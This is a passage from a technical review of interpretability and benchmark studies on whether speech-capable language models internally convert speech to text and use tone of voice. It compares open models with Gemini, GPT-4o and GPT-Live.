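| Random (159) | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| Character sequence (49) | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% | 3.1% | 32.5% |
| Character counts (48) | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 34.5% |
| Pitch and energy (2) | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% | 53.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 20% | 14% | 50% |

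Erasing the first-word directions reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy to 0.0% on all five tests. Removing the same number of random dimensions lowered accuracy far less, so Billa concluded that text representations are causally necessary.

Scores of 0% are too low to support that conclusion. If the erasure had removed only the words of a film review, the model could still answer "positive" or "negative" and would be right about half the time. To score 0% on a two-way test, a model has to give the wrong answer every time or stop giving valid answers. The second is much more likely, so the erasure probably damaged the model's ability to write an answer at all.

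Billa's procedure makes this plausible. The erasure remained active while the model generated its reply, so it also changed the activations the model used to produce its answer. The model may use the same directions to identify a spoken word and to write one. Billa also left *μ* out of the formula, because it was an average over audio positions and applying it to text made the model collapse. Without *μ*, the erasure removes both the concept and whatever all activations have in common along those directions, and the model may need that shared part to function.

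The random control does not rule this out. On average, 159 random dimensions out of about 4,096 contain roughly 4% of an activation's squared length, while the directions that predict text may contain much more. The control therefore matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the change. Removing the random dimensions also lowered Ultravox's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 12 points. Removing just two dimensions, for pitch and energy, lowered accuracy on the same test by 20 points, although the answers do not depend on pitch. Billa suspects that the probe picked up artefacts of the synthetic voices. Whatever the reason, a drop in accuracy is not good evidence that a model was using the erased concept to answer.

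The most convincing result is a moderate drop in Ultravox's accuracy on SST-2, from 86.1% to 63.8%, when Billa erased the character sequence. The model still scored above chance, so it could evidently still answer but had lost some of what it needed. But the same erasure lowered accuracy on AG News to 9.0%, well below chance.

A cleaner experiment would replace the activations at the audio positions with those from another recording, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and score only the permitted answers. If Ultravox then answered according to the review in the second recording, its answers would depend on the content of those activations. Showing that the answers depend on text in particular would require transferring only the directions that predict text.

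Billa also argues from the erasures that the models retain pitch and energy but largely fail to use them. Erasing both lowered Ultravox's score by only 3 points on MELD and 4 on MUStARD. This is unsurprising, because Ultravox's text model was frozen, which gave it little opportunity to learn to use tone. Qwen2-Audio lost 18 points on MELD, which Billa takes as a sign that it partly uses acoustic information. However, removing random dimensions lowered its score on the same test by 24 points, and Billa advises caution about all the MELD erasures.

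### What the study shows about Gemini

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only closed model in the study, Billa could compare only answers. The table sets its accuracy on clean recordings beside that of the open models and a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B:

| System | AG News | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA | MELD | MUStARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 85.0% | 88.5% | 79.3% | 38.8% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
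| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6% | 89.7% | 80.2% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 68.1% |
| Ultravox | 83.3% | 85.3% | 70.5% | 37.5% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5% | 82.2% | 62.8% | 8.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5% | 82.0% | 61.1% | 14.9% | 30.2% | 61.0% |

Gemini did better than every open speech model on all six tests. Its agreement with the cascade (κ) was between Ultravox's and that of the less cascade-like open models. This κ is difficult to interpret because Gemini had no matched cascade. Billa compared it with a cascade using Qwen2.5-7B, a different and probably much weaker text model, as the ten-point difference on TriviaQA suggests. Comparing Ultravox with a cascade that used the wrong text model lowered its κ by up to 0.30, on MUStARD. Gemini could therefore behave as much like a cascade as Ultravox does, or much less.

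The eight-point lead on MUStARD is the best sign in the study that Gemini used tone of voice. Gemini might also have led because it is a stronger text model and recognises more sarcasm from the words alone, or because the television scenes were in its training data. A matched test could have separated these explanations without access to the weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepts both text and audio, so a tester could give it a recording in one run and Whisper's transcript in another.

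Gemini lost its lead over the cascade when the recordings were noisy. Billa mixed recordings in two of the voices with a babble of other speakers. When the babble was as loud as the speech, Gemini's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, the steepest drop of any system on that test. The cascade lost only 2.6 points, so Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead to 5.6 behind. Billa attributes the cascade's smaller loss to Whisper, which OpenAI trained on a large and varied collection of recordings.

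This weakness does not seem typical of closed models, or even of Google's. In *AHELM*, Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed noisy speech better than any other system, with an error rate of 3.9%. The three cascades came second, third and fifth. *AHELM* used artificial hiss and environmental sounds instead of competing voices and scored transcription instead of answers, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a team choosing a system for noisy places would learn little about one Gemini model from another's results.

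Billa's study is limited evidence about Gemini Live. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answered in text from complete recordings, whereas Gemini Live speaks, works in real time and now runs on Gemini 4 Live. The results don't show whether Gemini 4 Live relies on internal text. They do show that a closed speech model need not share the open models' deficits on clean speech, and that good results on clean speech can hide a weakness in noise.

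### GPT-4o with audio and with transcripts

Outsiders have come closer to a matched test with GPT-4o, because OpenAI offers both an audio version, GPT-4o-Audio, and a text version. A tester can play a question to the audio version and give Whisper's transcript of it to the text version. This is the nearest equivalent of matched-backbone testing, since outsiders can't extract the audio model's text backbone and the text version is the best available substitute.

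Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceBench*, made this comparison on 6,783 spoken instructions, some recorded by people and most synthesised. They scored only the text of the replies. They also typed the instructions to the text model, which shows how much transcription errors cost. The overall score in the table is out of 100 and covers eight tests, of which the table lists six:

| Test | GPT-4o, typed | GPT-4o, Whisper's transcript | GPT-4o-Audio, speech |
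|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 89.75 | 87.23 | 86.14 |
| Elementary science (OBQA) | 94.29% | 92.97% | 89.23% |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 91.60% | 87.20% | 84.10% |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMSU) | 85.17% | 81.69% | 80.25% |
| Facts, US speakers (SD-QA) | 78.93% | 75.77% | 75.50% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.56% | 76.51% | 76.02% |
| Everyday questions (CommonEval, out of 5) | 4.63 | 4.47 | 4.49 |

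Transcription lowered GPT-4o's overall score by about 2.5 points, and the audio model scored another 1.1 points below the cascade. The two were practically equal on three of the six tests. The audio model did worse mainly on reasoning and on elementary science, where the difference was 17 of 455 questions. The recordings for these two tests and for MMSU are the longest in the benchmark, averaging around 20 seconds. The audio model may lose track of long spoken questions, or it may be weaker at reasoning for some other reason, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

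The difference is much larger for LLaMA-Omni, an open model that uses a Whisper encoder and Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues built a cascade from Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 76.77, while LLaMA-Omni scored 38.96. On the two multiple-choice tests, which should be answerable from a transcript alone, LLaMA-Omni scored 26% and 27%, close to chance. The two systems behave quite differently here even though their text models match and the acoustic surplus is near zero.

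LLaMA-Omni is therefore a counterexample to the idea that speech models in general are equivalent to a transcriber followed by a text model. Developers seem to achieve this equivalence to varying degrees by training a model to treat spoken and written words alike. All four models in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) also scored lower on speech than on matching text. GPT-4o-Audio's small deficit suggests that OpenAI largely solved this problem, at least for clean speech.

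The official VoiceBench leaderboard has slightly different scores but a similar pattern. Codesota's *voicebench*, a copy from April 2026, lists 87.8 for Whisper with GPT-4o and 86.75 for GPT-4o-Audio. Kimi-Audio scores 76.91, just below the cascade with Llama-3.1-8B at 77.48. An open speech model, Ultravox-GLM-4P7, leads with 88.86, and Codesota's *VoiceBench* also places it first as of late March. Its name suggests that it contains a text model from the GLM family. Without a score for that text model with Whisper's transcripts, its lead over GPT-4o-Audio doesn't show which of the two processes sound better.

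AHELM also tested a cascade built entirely from OpenAI models, with GPT-4o mini Transcribe passing transcripts to GPT-4o. Across ten areas, it ranked above 9 of the 14 audio models. The cascades did badly at tasks such as identifying music, which depend on information that a transcript can't capture, but few people use a voice assistant mainly for such tasks.

These results fit the hypothesis that GPT-4o-Audio answers ordinary spoken questions much as GPT-4o answers transcripts. They can't confirm it, because two systems that each get 86 of 100 questions right could miss the same 14 questions or entirely different ones. OpenAI has also not disclosed whether the two versions of GPT-4o share their weights, so the text version may be an imperfect match. GPT-4o-Audio may also differ from the version that ran in Advanced Voice Mode, where the model also had to speak its answers.

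Researchers could remove the first of these weaknesses without new access to OpenAI's models. The AHELM team published every answer that each system gave, including two versions of GPT-4o-Audio and the cascades built on GPT-4o. Anyone can calculate κ and count shared wrong answers from these files. To interpret the result, they would also need a ceiling, which they could get by comparing two GPT-4o cascades that use different transcribers. If GPT-4o-Audio's answers matched a cascade's nearly as often as the two cascades' answers matched each other, the case for equivalence would be much stronger. This would still be evidence only about behaviour, since a model can give the same answers as a text model without turning speech into text internally.

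GPT-Live requires a different test. When it delegates a question to a text model, that model probably receives only text, so the whole system works as a cascade for that question, however the voice model represents speech. Developers choose the text model in the API, so a tester could ask GPT-Live-1 questions that it delegates, give Whisper's transcripts of the same questions to the same text model, and compare the answers one by one. Disagreement beyond the text model's normal variation would come from how the voice model phrased the request or reworded the reply. This comparison is not possible for questions that GPT-Live-1 answers on its own, because OpenAI does not offer a text version of the voice model.

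## Internal text in models that speak, and whether native training changes it

Billa found readable words inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, but both models answer in text, so some of those words may be preparation for writing the answer. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) looked for written words inside models that reply in audio tokens and so have no obvious need for them. They found many in some models and almost none in others, depending on whether a model had started as a text model and on what it was then trained on. OpenAI and Google don't disclose either fact about their voice models.

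### Interleaved training

The models learn from sequences that switch between text and speech, the method Maimon and colleagues used in their scaling study. Each word in a sequence appears in only one form, so the model never receives the sound of "ibuprofen" next to its spelling. It is trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe speech. If the sound of a word still leads to its written form in the middle layers, the model has learned the connection from context.

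The speech tokens come from a codebook of 500 entries and mainly encode the sounds of the words, so these models have little else to represent.

### Three ways of finding a word

Sternberg and colleagues applied three decoding methods to the activations at the positions of the speech tokens:

- The logit lens works as it did in Billa's study.
- The latent lens compares the activation with the average activations that written words produce at the same layer of the same model, and ranks the words by similarity.
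- A linear probe, trained on 5 million positions in transcribed speech, predicts the word directly.

A word counts as recovered if it is among the top ten candidates at any of its positions in any layer. The main test set consists of 282 short prompts read by a synthesiser, such as "The capital of France is". For the best model, built on the 3B version of Llama 3.2, the results were:

| Method | Current word, synthetic prompts | Current word, natural speech | Next word, natural speech |
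|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% | 57.4% |

This measure is generous because a typical word covers six speech tokens and the model has 28 layers, which gives each word more than 150 chances to appear in a top ten. Unrelated words of similar frequency had the same chances, but on the synthetic prompts they reached only about 15% with the latent lens and 9% with the probe. The logit lens still recovered many words under stricter rules. It ranked the correct word first at least once in 37% of cases, and placed it in the top ten at the word's final speech token in 34%.

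The natural speech came from seven collections, five of which had also supplied training data. This overlap does not seem to explain the results, because recovery was just as high on the other two, VCTK and Flickr8k. The latent lens did much worse on some of the five, recovering only about a quarter of the words in Spoken Wikipedia recordings. The probe's high scores may not show that the model converts sound patterns into words, because a probe trained on 5 million examples can learn to do that itself.

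### From speech to text and back

The logit lens also shows which kind of token each layer favours. When the Llama model's input and output are both speech, speech tokens receive most of the probability up to about layer 2, text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last few layers. The model's activations therefore go from speech-like to text-like and back. With written input, text tokens dominate throughout.

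The middle layers hold predictions as well as a transcript. For the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens shows "London", although nobody has said it. Across the prompts, the correct answer reached the top ten in 42% of cases. Words often form gradually, so "kingdom" first appears as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack". The lens also shows errors typical of mishearing, such as "line" for "lime". Sternberg and colleagues found that the model does not consistently transcribe first and then predict.

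They caution that decoding a word from a model does not establish that the model uses it. They also found that models with more readable words were better at preferring a true spoken statement to a false one (a rank correlation of 0.70). This doesn't establish use either, because starting from a text model and interleaving speech with text could improve both things separately. The team did not increase or remove the internal text to see whether knowledge changed.

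### What the ablation shows

To find the cause of the effect, Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the Llama model that differed in their starting point and data. This is the most important part of the study for transfer. The table gives the share of spoken words that the logit lens recovered in any layer:

| Starting point | Training data | In the top 10 | In the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
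| Text model | 1/3 interleaved (original model) | 61.9% | 73.8% |
| Text model | 1/3 interleaved (retrained) | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Text model | 2/3 interleaved | 49.1% | 65.0% |
| Text model | 5/6 interleaved | 2.7% | 17.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never interleaved | 3.8% | 18.9% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never interleaved | 5.8% | 25.3% |
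| Random weights | 1/3 interleaved | 2.2% | 15.6% |

Neither starting from a text model nor training on interleaved data is enough alone. A text model then trained on separate speech and text shows almost no latent transcription, and neither does a randomly initialised model trained on interleaved data. The original and retrained models, which share a recipe, differ by 13 points, which gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. The drop from about 49% to below 6% is far larger.

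The result for 5/6 interleaving is harder to explain. This model started from a text model and was trained on interleaved data, yet it showed almost no latent transcription. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving left too little pure speech and pure text in the training data. The result needs repeating, because it comes from a single model and the change from 2/3 to 5/6 is so abrupt. For now, knowing that a developer started from a text model and used interleaving is not enough to infer latent transcription.

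The ablation also used only the logit lens. The team applied the latent lens and the probes to just three models, all of which had both ingredients. A low score in the table therefore means that the output step cannot decode the words, but they may still be present in another form, as they apparently were in the early layers of Qwen2-Audio.

### Inside Qwen-Omni and a descendant of Moshi

Sternberg and colleagues studied research models. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-Omni, which Alibaba released for general use. The paper applied the logit lens to the Thinker, the part of the model that writes the answer. Because the Thinker outputs text, it could not show a return to speech tokens in the last layers.

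In Fan and colleagues' best example, the question is which president had to resign. When asked to transcribe the clip, the model produced only fragments, but at the audio positions the lens showed "water" and "gate" next to each other, then "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". They conclude that the middle layers contain concepts inferred from the sound rather than a transcript. They admit that a failed transcription does not prove that the words were never spoken. If the clip contained the word "Watergate", the lens may just have recovered a word that the model failed to transcribe.

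All the clips and prompts were in English, but 38.5% of the top-ranked words were Chinese, which literal transcription of English speech would not produce. The Chinese word for music came first five times as often on music clips as on other clips, so its ranking depended on the sound. Qwen3-Omni probably inherited this mixture of languages from Alibaba's text models, and a closed model built on a different text model would presumably show a different mixture.

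Fan and colleagues also measured how much the sound contributes by changing the recording while keeping the written multiple-choice question the same. In the middle layers, the option that ranked highest at the audio positions was correct 40% of the time with the real clip, 32% with another clip of the same category and 22% with silence (guessing gives 25%). Qwen2.5-Omni showed a similar pattern. The effect is real but smaller than the paper's title suggests. The median rank of the correct answer was about 2,300 out of 152,000 tokens, so nobody could read the answer from the lens on a typical clip. More than half of the clips were of sounds other than speech.

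Their test of whether the model uses this content is cleaner than Billa's erasures. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly, blanked the sound so that it answered wrongly, and copied the activations at the audio positions from the original run into the blanked one. Copying the early layers restored all ten answers, copying the middle layers restored nine, and copying the last fifth of the layers restored none. The model therefore uses the information at those positions, and has moved it to other positions before the final layers. But the copied activations contain everything the model extracted from the sound, so the test does not show that the text-like part produces the answer.

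The closest evidence for Moshi's design comes from PersonaPlex, NVIDIA's descendant of Moshi, which also has no text stream for the user's words. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex while a user asked about renewable energy and "their pros and cons". The model was silent, but its middle layers contained guesses at the user's next word, such as "pro" after "their" and "cons" after "and".

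So a full-duplex model can represent speech internally as written words even when it never has to transcribe that speech. It is unclear how often this happens, because Chang and colleagues give only selected examples of the written words, and their numerical measure tracks predictions of the user's audio tokens, not the written words. PersonaPlex also had more direct training in matching sounds to words than Sternberg's models did, because Kyutai trained Moshi with each word of Moshi's own speech aligned to its spelling.

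None of these studies examined Kimi-Audio, but its Qwen2.5 backbone and speech-recognition tokens make readable words likely there too.

### Why spoken questions still get worse answers

The models usually don't answer spoken and written questions equally well, even if they turn speech into something like text. Two studies have examined the internals of open models to find out why.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, attached a Whisper encoder to four text models and trained each in two ways on 1,604 hours of synthetic spoken instructions. On average, the trained models scored about 25% lower on spoken questions than the original text models did on written ones. A drop of 8.8% also appeared on written questions, and the remaining 16.5% appeared only with speech. This split resembles the one Cuervo and colleagues draw between forgetting and misalignment.

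Xiang and colleagues compared these models' activations for each written word with those for each slice of the spoken version. The slices most similar to each word came in nearly the same order as the words (rank correlation 0.85), although the models weren't trained to align the two. The closer the match, the smaller the gap tended to be. This relationship was strong (*R*² = 0.81) in models trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. It was much weaker when training changed all the weights.

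Xiang and colleagues then tested for a causal link. In each spoken question, they found the three slices that matched their written words worst and turned their vectors to point in the same direction as the vectors for those words. Accuracy on factual questions changed as follows:

| Model | Speech | Three slices changed | All matched slices changed | Written question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.8% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
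| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 36.5% | 32.9% | 34.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 38.9% | 40.5% | 38.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights trained | 33.5% | 38.5% | 38.7% | 43.6% |

Changing three slices improved three of the four models. However, the method gives the model information from the correct written question. In one case, the change corrected a model that had confused "Brittany" with "Britain", as supplying the right word might. More surprisingly, changing every matched slice never raised accuracy to the level of written questions. Either the remaining slices interfere, or much of the gap comes from something other than the direction of these vectors.

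*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* locates part of the problem later in the network. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, activations for spoken and written versions of a question become similar in the middle layers. The study then followed the answer margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor:

*m* = *q*(correct) − max *q*(wrong)

Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 reasoning questions correctly only in writing. Its margin in the last six layers was 0.14 higher for the written version of these questions, and 0.23 higher for the spoken version of the 107 questions it got right only in speech. Similar middle layers therefore do not guarantee the same answer. The comparison shows where the written and spoken versions diverge but not why, because the study sorted the questions by outcome.

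Qwen2.5-Omni got 178 questions wrong only when they were spoken, and 123 of those had correct transcripts, so mishearing is not the main cause. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected 50 of those 123 answers, which suggests that the length of the speech sequence is itself a difficulty. The gap between speech and text also varied by type of question, from zero on navigation to about 38 points on puzzles that require following who is lying through a chain of statements. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations of speech and text were only weakly similar even in the middle layers, so the gap has different causes in different open models.

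GPT-4o's gap on the same reasoning tests is 7.5 points in VoiceBench, compared with 12.8 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Errors in hearing, weaker reasoning from speech, or differences between the two versions of GPT-4o could all contribute. An outsider could test whether length plays the same role as in Qwen2.5-Omni by speeding up the recordings and counting how many answers change from wrong to right.

### If a closed model began as a text model

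What OpenAI and Google have disclosed does not rule out a text model as the starting point, so both possibilities need considering.

If a closed voice model began as a text model, we can base a prediction on the ablation only if we also know whether later training connected spoken words with written ones. Interleaving does this, as did the distillation used for Ultravox and whatever training Alibaba gave Qwen3-Omni. Developers of commercial assistants have a strong reason to include something similar, since much of an assistant's knowledge comes from text and users will ask for it aloud.

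Latent transcription is therefore likely in such a model. It recurs in open models with different text backbones, audio encodings and output types, all of which started as text models. The details are less likely to transfer. The language of the readable words depends on the text model, and the layers become speech-like again only if the same network generates the audio tokens. Nobody has disclosed whether GPT-4o or GPT-Live uses the same network for this.

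### If its training was native

For a model trained on speech and text together from the start, the nearest match in the ablation is the randomly initialised model with interleaved data, in which the lens recovered 2.2% of words. Taken at face value, this result predicts that a natively trained model has hardly any readable text inside.

A serious objection is that the retrained models had little training. Each learned from 20,000 batches of 32 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 1.3 billion tokens. That is less than half a token per parameter, compared with 125 for SODA's 4B model, which Manakul and colleagues trained from scratch. A randomly initialised model with so little training has barely learned English, so it is unsurprising that its middle layers do not contain the right English words. The versions that started from Llama also had Llama's earlier training on text.

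The ablation therefore changes both whether the model learned text first and how well it knows text. If the order matters, a large natively trained model should have little latent transcription, but if competence matters, it should have plenty, because its developer would have trained it on enormous amounts of text alongside the speech. The small randomly initialized models cannot separate these explanations, so they are only weak evidence that native training prevents latent transcription.

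A natively trained model could also develop a shared representation of speech and text that the output step cannot convert into words. The logit lens would miss this representation, but a probe or the latent lens might detect it.

SODA offers a better test because its 1.7B model has one version trained from scratch and another that began as a text model. If a researcher applied all three decoding methods to both and found similar numbers of words, the order of training would matter little. SODA can also transcribe speech on request, which Sternberg's models never learned to do, so finding readable words in it would be less surprising. But closed assistants can transcribe too, which makes SODA the more realistic comparison. Its largest version has only 4 billion parameters, so a negative result might not hold for a much larger model.

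### What GPT-Live's transcripts and delegated requests can establish

GPT-Live-1 natively provides transcripts and the text of its replies, but this doesn't establish that the model represents speech as text internally. Even if the voice model produces the transcripts itself, it could do so in a branch that plays no part in composing the answer. The model could also take the transcript back as input, as Moshi does with its own text stream. That would be explicit transcription, but the middle layers at the audio positions might still contain no readable words. The text of the reply is even weaker evidence about how the model represents the user's speech, because it records only the model's own words.

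If the text model receives only text, as seems likely, delegation requires a conversion into words. But that conversion may happen at the very end, when the voice model writes its request, or in a separate transcriber. A server assembles the messages that users see in ChatGPT, so they are even further removed from the voice model's activations.

OpenAI's API lists keyword biasing among GPT-Live-1's abilities, which would allow a more informative experiment. In speech recognition, keyword biasing usually means telling the system which unusual words to expect. A tester could bias the model towards one drug name and then say a similar-sounding one. If the transcript changed to the expected name but the spoken answer still concerned the right drug, the answer would not depend on that transcript. If both changed, either the transcript and the answer share some stage of processing, or the keyword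 list influenced each separately. Neither outcome would show whether the model's internal processing contains written words, because testing that requires a lens or a probe, which only someone with access to the activations can apply.

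## Whether models use tone of voice, emotion and speaker identity

A voice assistant may answer a tearful user exactly as it answers a cheerful one for at least three reasons. The tone may be absent from the model's activations because the encoder discarded it. It may be present, so that a probe could detect it, but have no effect on the answer. Or the model may use the tone but not comment on it, because its developer trained it not to discuss such things. All three can produce the same test score, but findings about them differ in how likely they are to transfer from open models to closed ones. The first depends on how a model encodes sound, the second largely on its training, and the third on one company's policy.

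### How LISTEN sets words against tone

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN to separate the emotion in a speaker's words from the emotion in the voice. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions use short recordings from existing collections, in four conditions:

- Neutral words: actors say sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions.
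- Matched: the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- Mismatched: the two conflict, as in sarcastic lines from television.
- No words: the recording contains only laughs, sighs or similar sounds.

In the first three conditions, the model receives the transcript, the recording or both, and the correct answer depends on the input. For a neutral sentence spoken in an angry voice, the correct answer is "neutral" for the transcript and "anger" for the recording.

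The benchmark compares each score with a baseline that accounts for how often the model gives each answer. The baseline is the sum of *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ over all emotions, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of questions for which *i* is correct. Without it, a model that nearly always answers "neutral" would appear to do well on neutral items, since it would get nearly every one right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the transcripts of neutral sentences, but its baseline was also 96.6%, so the score shows only how often it chose "neutral".

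Five models took the audio tests: three open ones and two closed ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sixth, Qwen3-Instruct, has scores only for transcripts. No OpenAI model took part. The table gives accuracy, with the baseline in brackets:

| Model | Neutral words, audio | Neutral words, audio and transcript | Matched, audio | Mismatched, audio | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% (10.9%) | 19.8% (11.8%) | 36.6% (14.1%) | 38.5% (29.5%) | 22.7% (11.4%) |
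| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% (11.3%) | 25.3% (11.8%) | 42.4% (15.8%) | 37.4% (26.7%) | 21.0% (12.6%) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% (11.5%) | 15.2% (12.1%) | 36.0% (15.6%) | 36.0% (31.0%) | 22.7% (11.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% (10.7%) | 24.6% (11.0%) | 30.7% (12.3%) | 35.8% (15.5%) | 18.0% (12.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% (12.8%) | 41.7% (12.9%) | 37.6% (16.9%) | 36.9% (22.5%) | 15.7% (9.3%) |
| Always the commonest emotion | 16.9% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

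Chen and colleagues conclude that current models largely transcribe rather than listen, but the first column does not fully support this. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about three times their baselines on sentences whose words gave no clue, so they must have used the voice to some extent. The second column gives better evidence that models rely more on words than on voice. Adding a neutral transcript cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the recording was the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so this weakness did not transfer to it.

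Poor recognition of emotion did transfer from open to closed models. From audio alone, no model did better on the mismatched lines than a program that always gives the most common answer. No model beat that program on laughs and sighs either, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last on these. On sarcastic lines, the models mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests that they detected a conflict but could not identify the emotion behind it. LISTEN scores only answers, so it can't show whether information about tone was absent from the models or present but unused.

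### What open models represent but do not use

Researchers who have a model's weights can tell these two cases apart. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same people saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They trained probes to identify the style at each layer, then asked three of the models to describe the tone in their own words. Guessing would be correct 14.3% of the time.

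| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| Probe, final layer | 78–80% | 74% | 60% |
| Model's own answer | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |
| Model's own answer, whispered speech | 1.2% | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| Dependence on words | 97.7% | 27.2% | 84.4% |

The last row is a ratio, *W*/(*W* + *S*), where *W* measures how much the model's answers vary with the words and *S* how much they vary with the style. Both are rescaled mutual information. A model that answers "angry" whenever it hears "Go to hell!" has a ratio close to 1. Chroma-4B gave that answer for all seven styles, including laughter. The ratio is biased upwards because the recordings contain many more sentences than styles. Koduru and colleagues corrected for this by sorting the sentences into seven groups, and the gap between the two Qwen models remained.

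Slightly more information about speaking style can be read from Qwen2-Audio's final layers than from Qwen2.5-Omni's, but Qwen2-Audio's answers reflect far less of it. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training in producing speech. If they are right, GPT-4o may also make good use of style, since it produces speech too. However, the two Qwen models also have different text backbones and training data, which could explain the difference. Chroma-4B also produces speech, yet its answers depend mostly on the words spoken.

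In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) allow for the further possibility that a model represents the wrong tone. They tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, on emotions and on questions that differ from statements only in intonation. The logit lens recovered the correct category from the late layers in eight of 11 combinations of model and recordings, and in seven the models' answers did not make full use of the sound. Billa's erasures had also suggested that models retain pitch and energy but hardly use them. The information was clearly absent in one case, a collection of emotional speech on which probes of Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder did worse than probes of an untrained network.

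To measure use, Peng and Nuchged gave each model three inputs: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written description of the tone. If the scores are *B*, *A* and *R*, then

recovery = (*A* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

Suppose a model recognises 40% of questions from the transcript, 55% from the recording and 90% when a note describes the intonation. The recording adds 15 points and the note adds 50, so the model's recovery is 15/50, or 30%. Since the model can use the intonation when a note describes it, the shortfall must come from how it handles the sound. The calculation needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models that accept both text and audio.

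### What OpenAI trained GPT-4o to withhold

The open-model studies don't cover the third case, such as GPT-4o's training not to identify speakers by voice. In the system card, OpenAI allows an exception when the content identifies the speaker. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln.

OpenAI also distinguishes two kinds of inference about a speaker. GPT-4o should refuse to infer what the sound alone cannot establish, such as intelligence, race, occupation, personality or gender identity. It should answer questions about accent or nationality, but cautiously, for example by replying that the speaker sounds British. The card compares an early version with the released one:

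| Test | Correct behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a speaker by voice | Refuse | 83% | 98% |
| Identify a speaker from content | Answer | 70% | 83% |
| Infer a trait | Refuse or answer cautiously, depending on the trait | 60% | 84% |

The card's text gives the first two gains as 14 and 12 points, presumably because of rounding. The released model still failed on 17% of the identification requests it should have answered, and OpenAI warns that it may refuse some of these by mistake. The third row combines both kinds of trait, so the 16% of responses that were still wrong could be forbidden guesses about intelligence or unnecessary refusals to discuss an accent.

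OpenAI mostly tested GPT-4o with synthetic speech, but for these tests the system card does not specify which recordings OpenAI used, how many it used or how it worded the requests.

Neither list of traits includes emotion. The lists give examples and may be incomplete, but nothing in them suggests that GPT-4o should refuse to describe a worried voice. OpenAI may also have intended GPT-4o to give two people identical replies. According to the card, the company trained it on diverse voices so that it would perform and behave the same for all of them. OpenAI says its red teamers tested GPT-Live on speaker identification and sensitive traits, among other topics, but its account of that work includes no scores for either.

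### How a refusal can pass for an inability to hear

Most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly, its accuracy is (1 − *r*)*a*, regardless of how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly.

*SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open and closed models on speech in languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including English and Chinese. The models had to classify the speaker's age group, emotion and gender, and judge whether two clips came from the same person. The table gives scores out of 100 for questions written in English. Emotion scores are accuracy, and the others are macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight.

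| Model | Age | Emotion | Gender | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7B | 15.2 | 16.3 | 65.0 | 15.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 35.4 | 36.9 | 92.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30B | 39.6 | 15.9 | 95.8 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9 | 19.5 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
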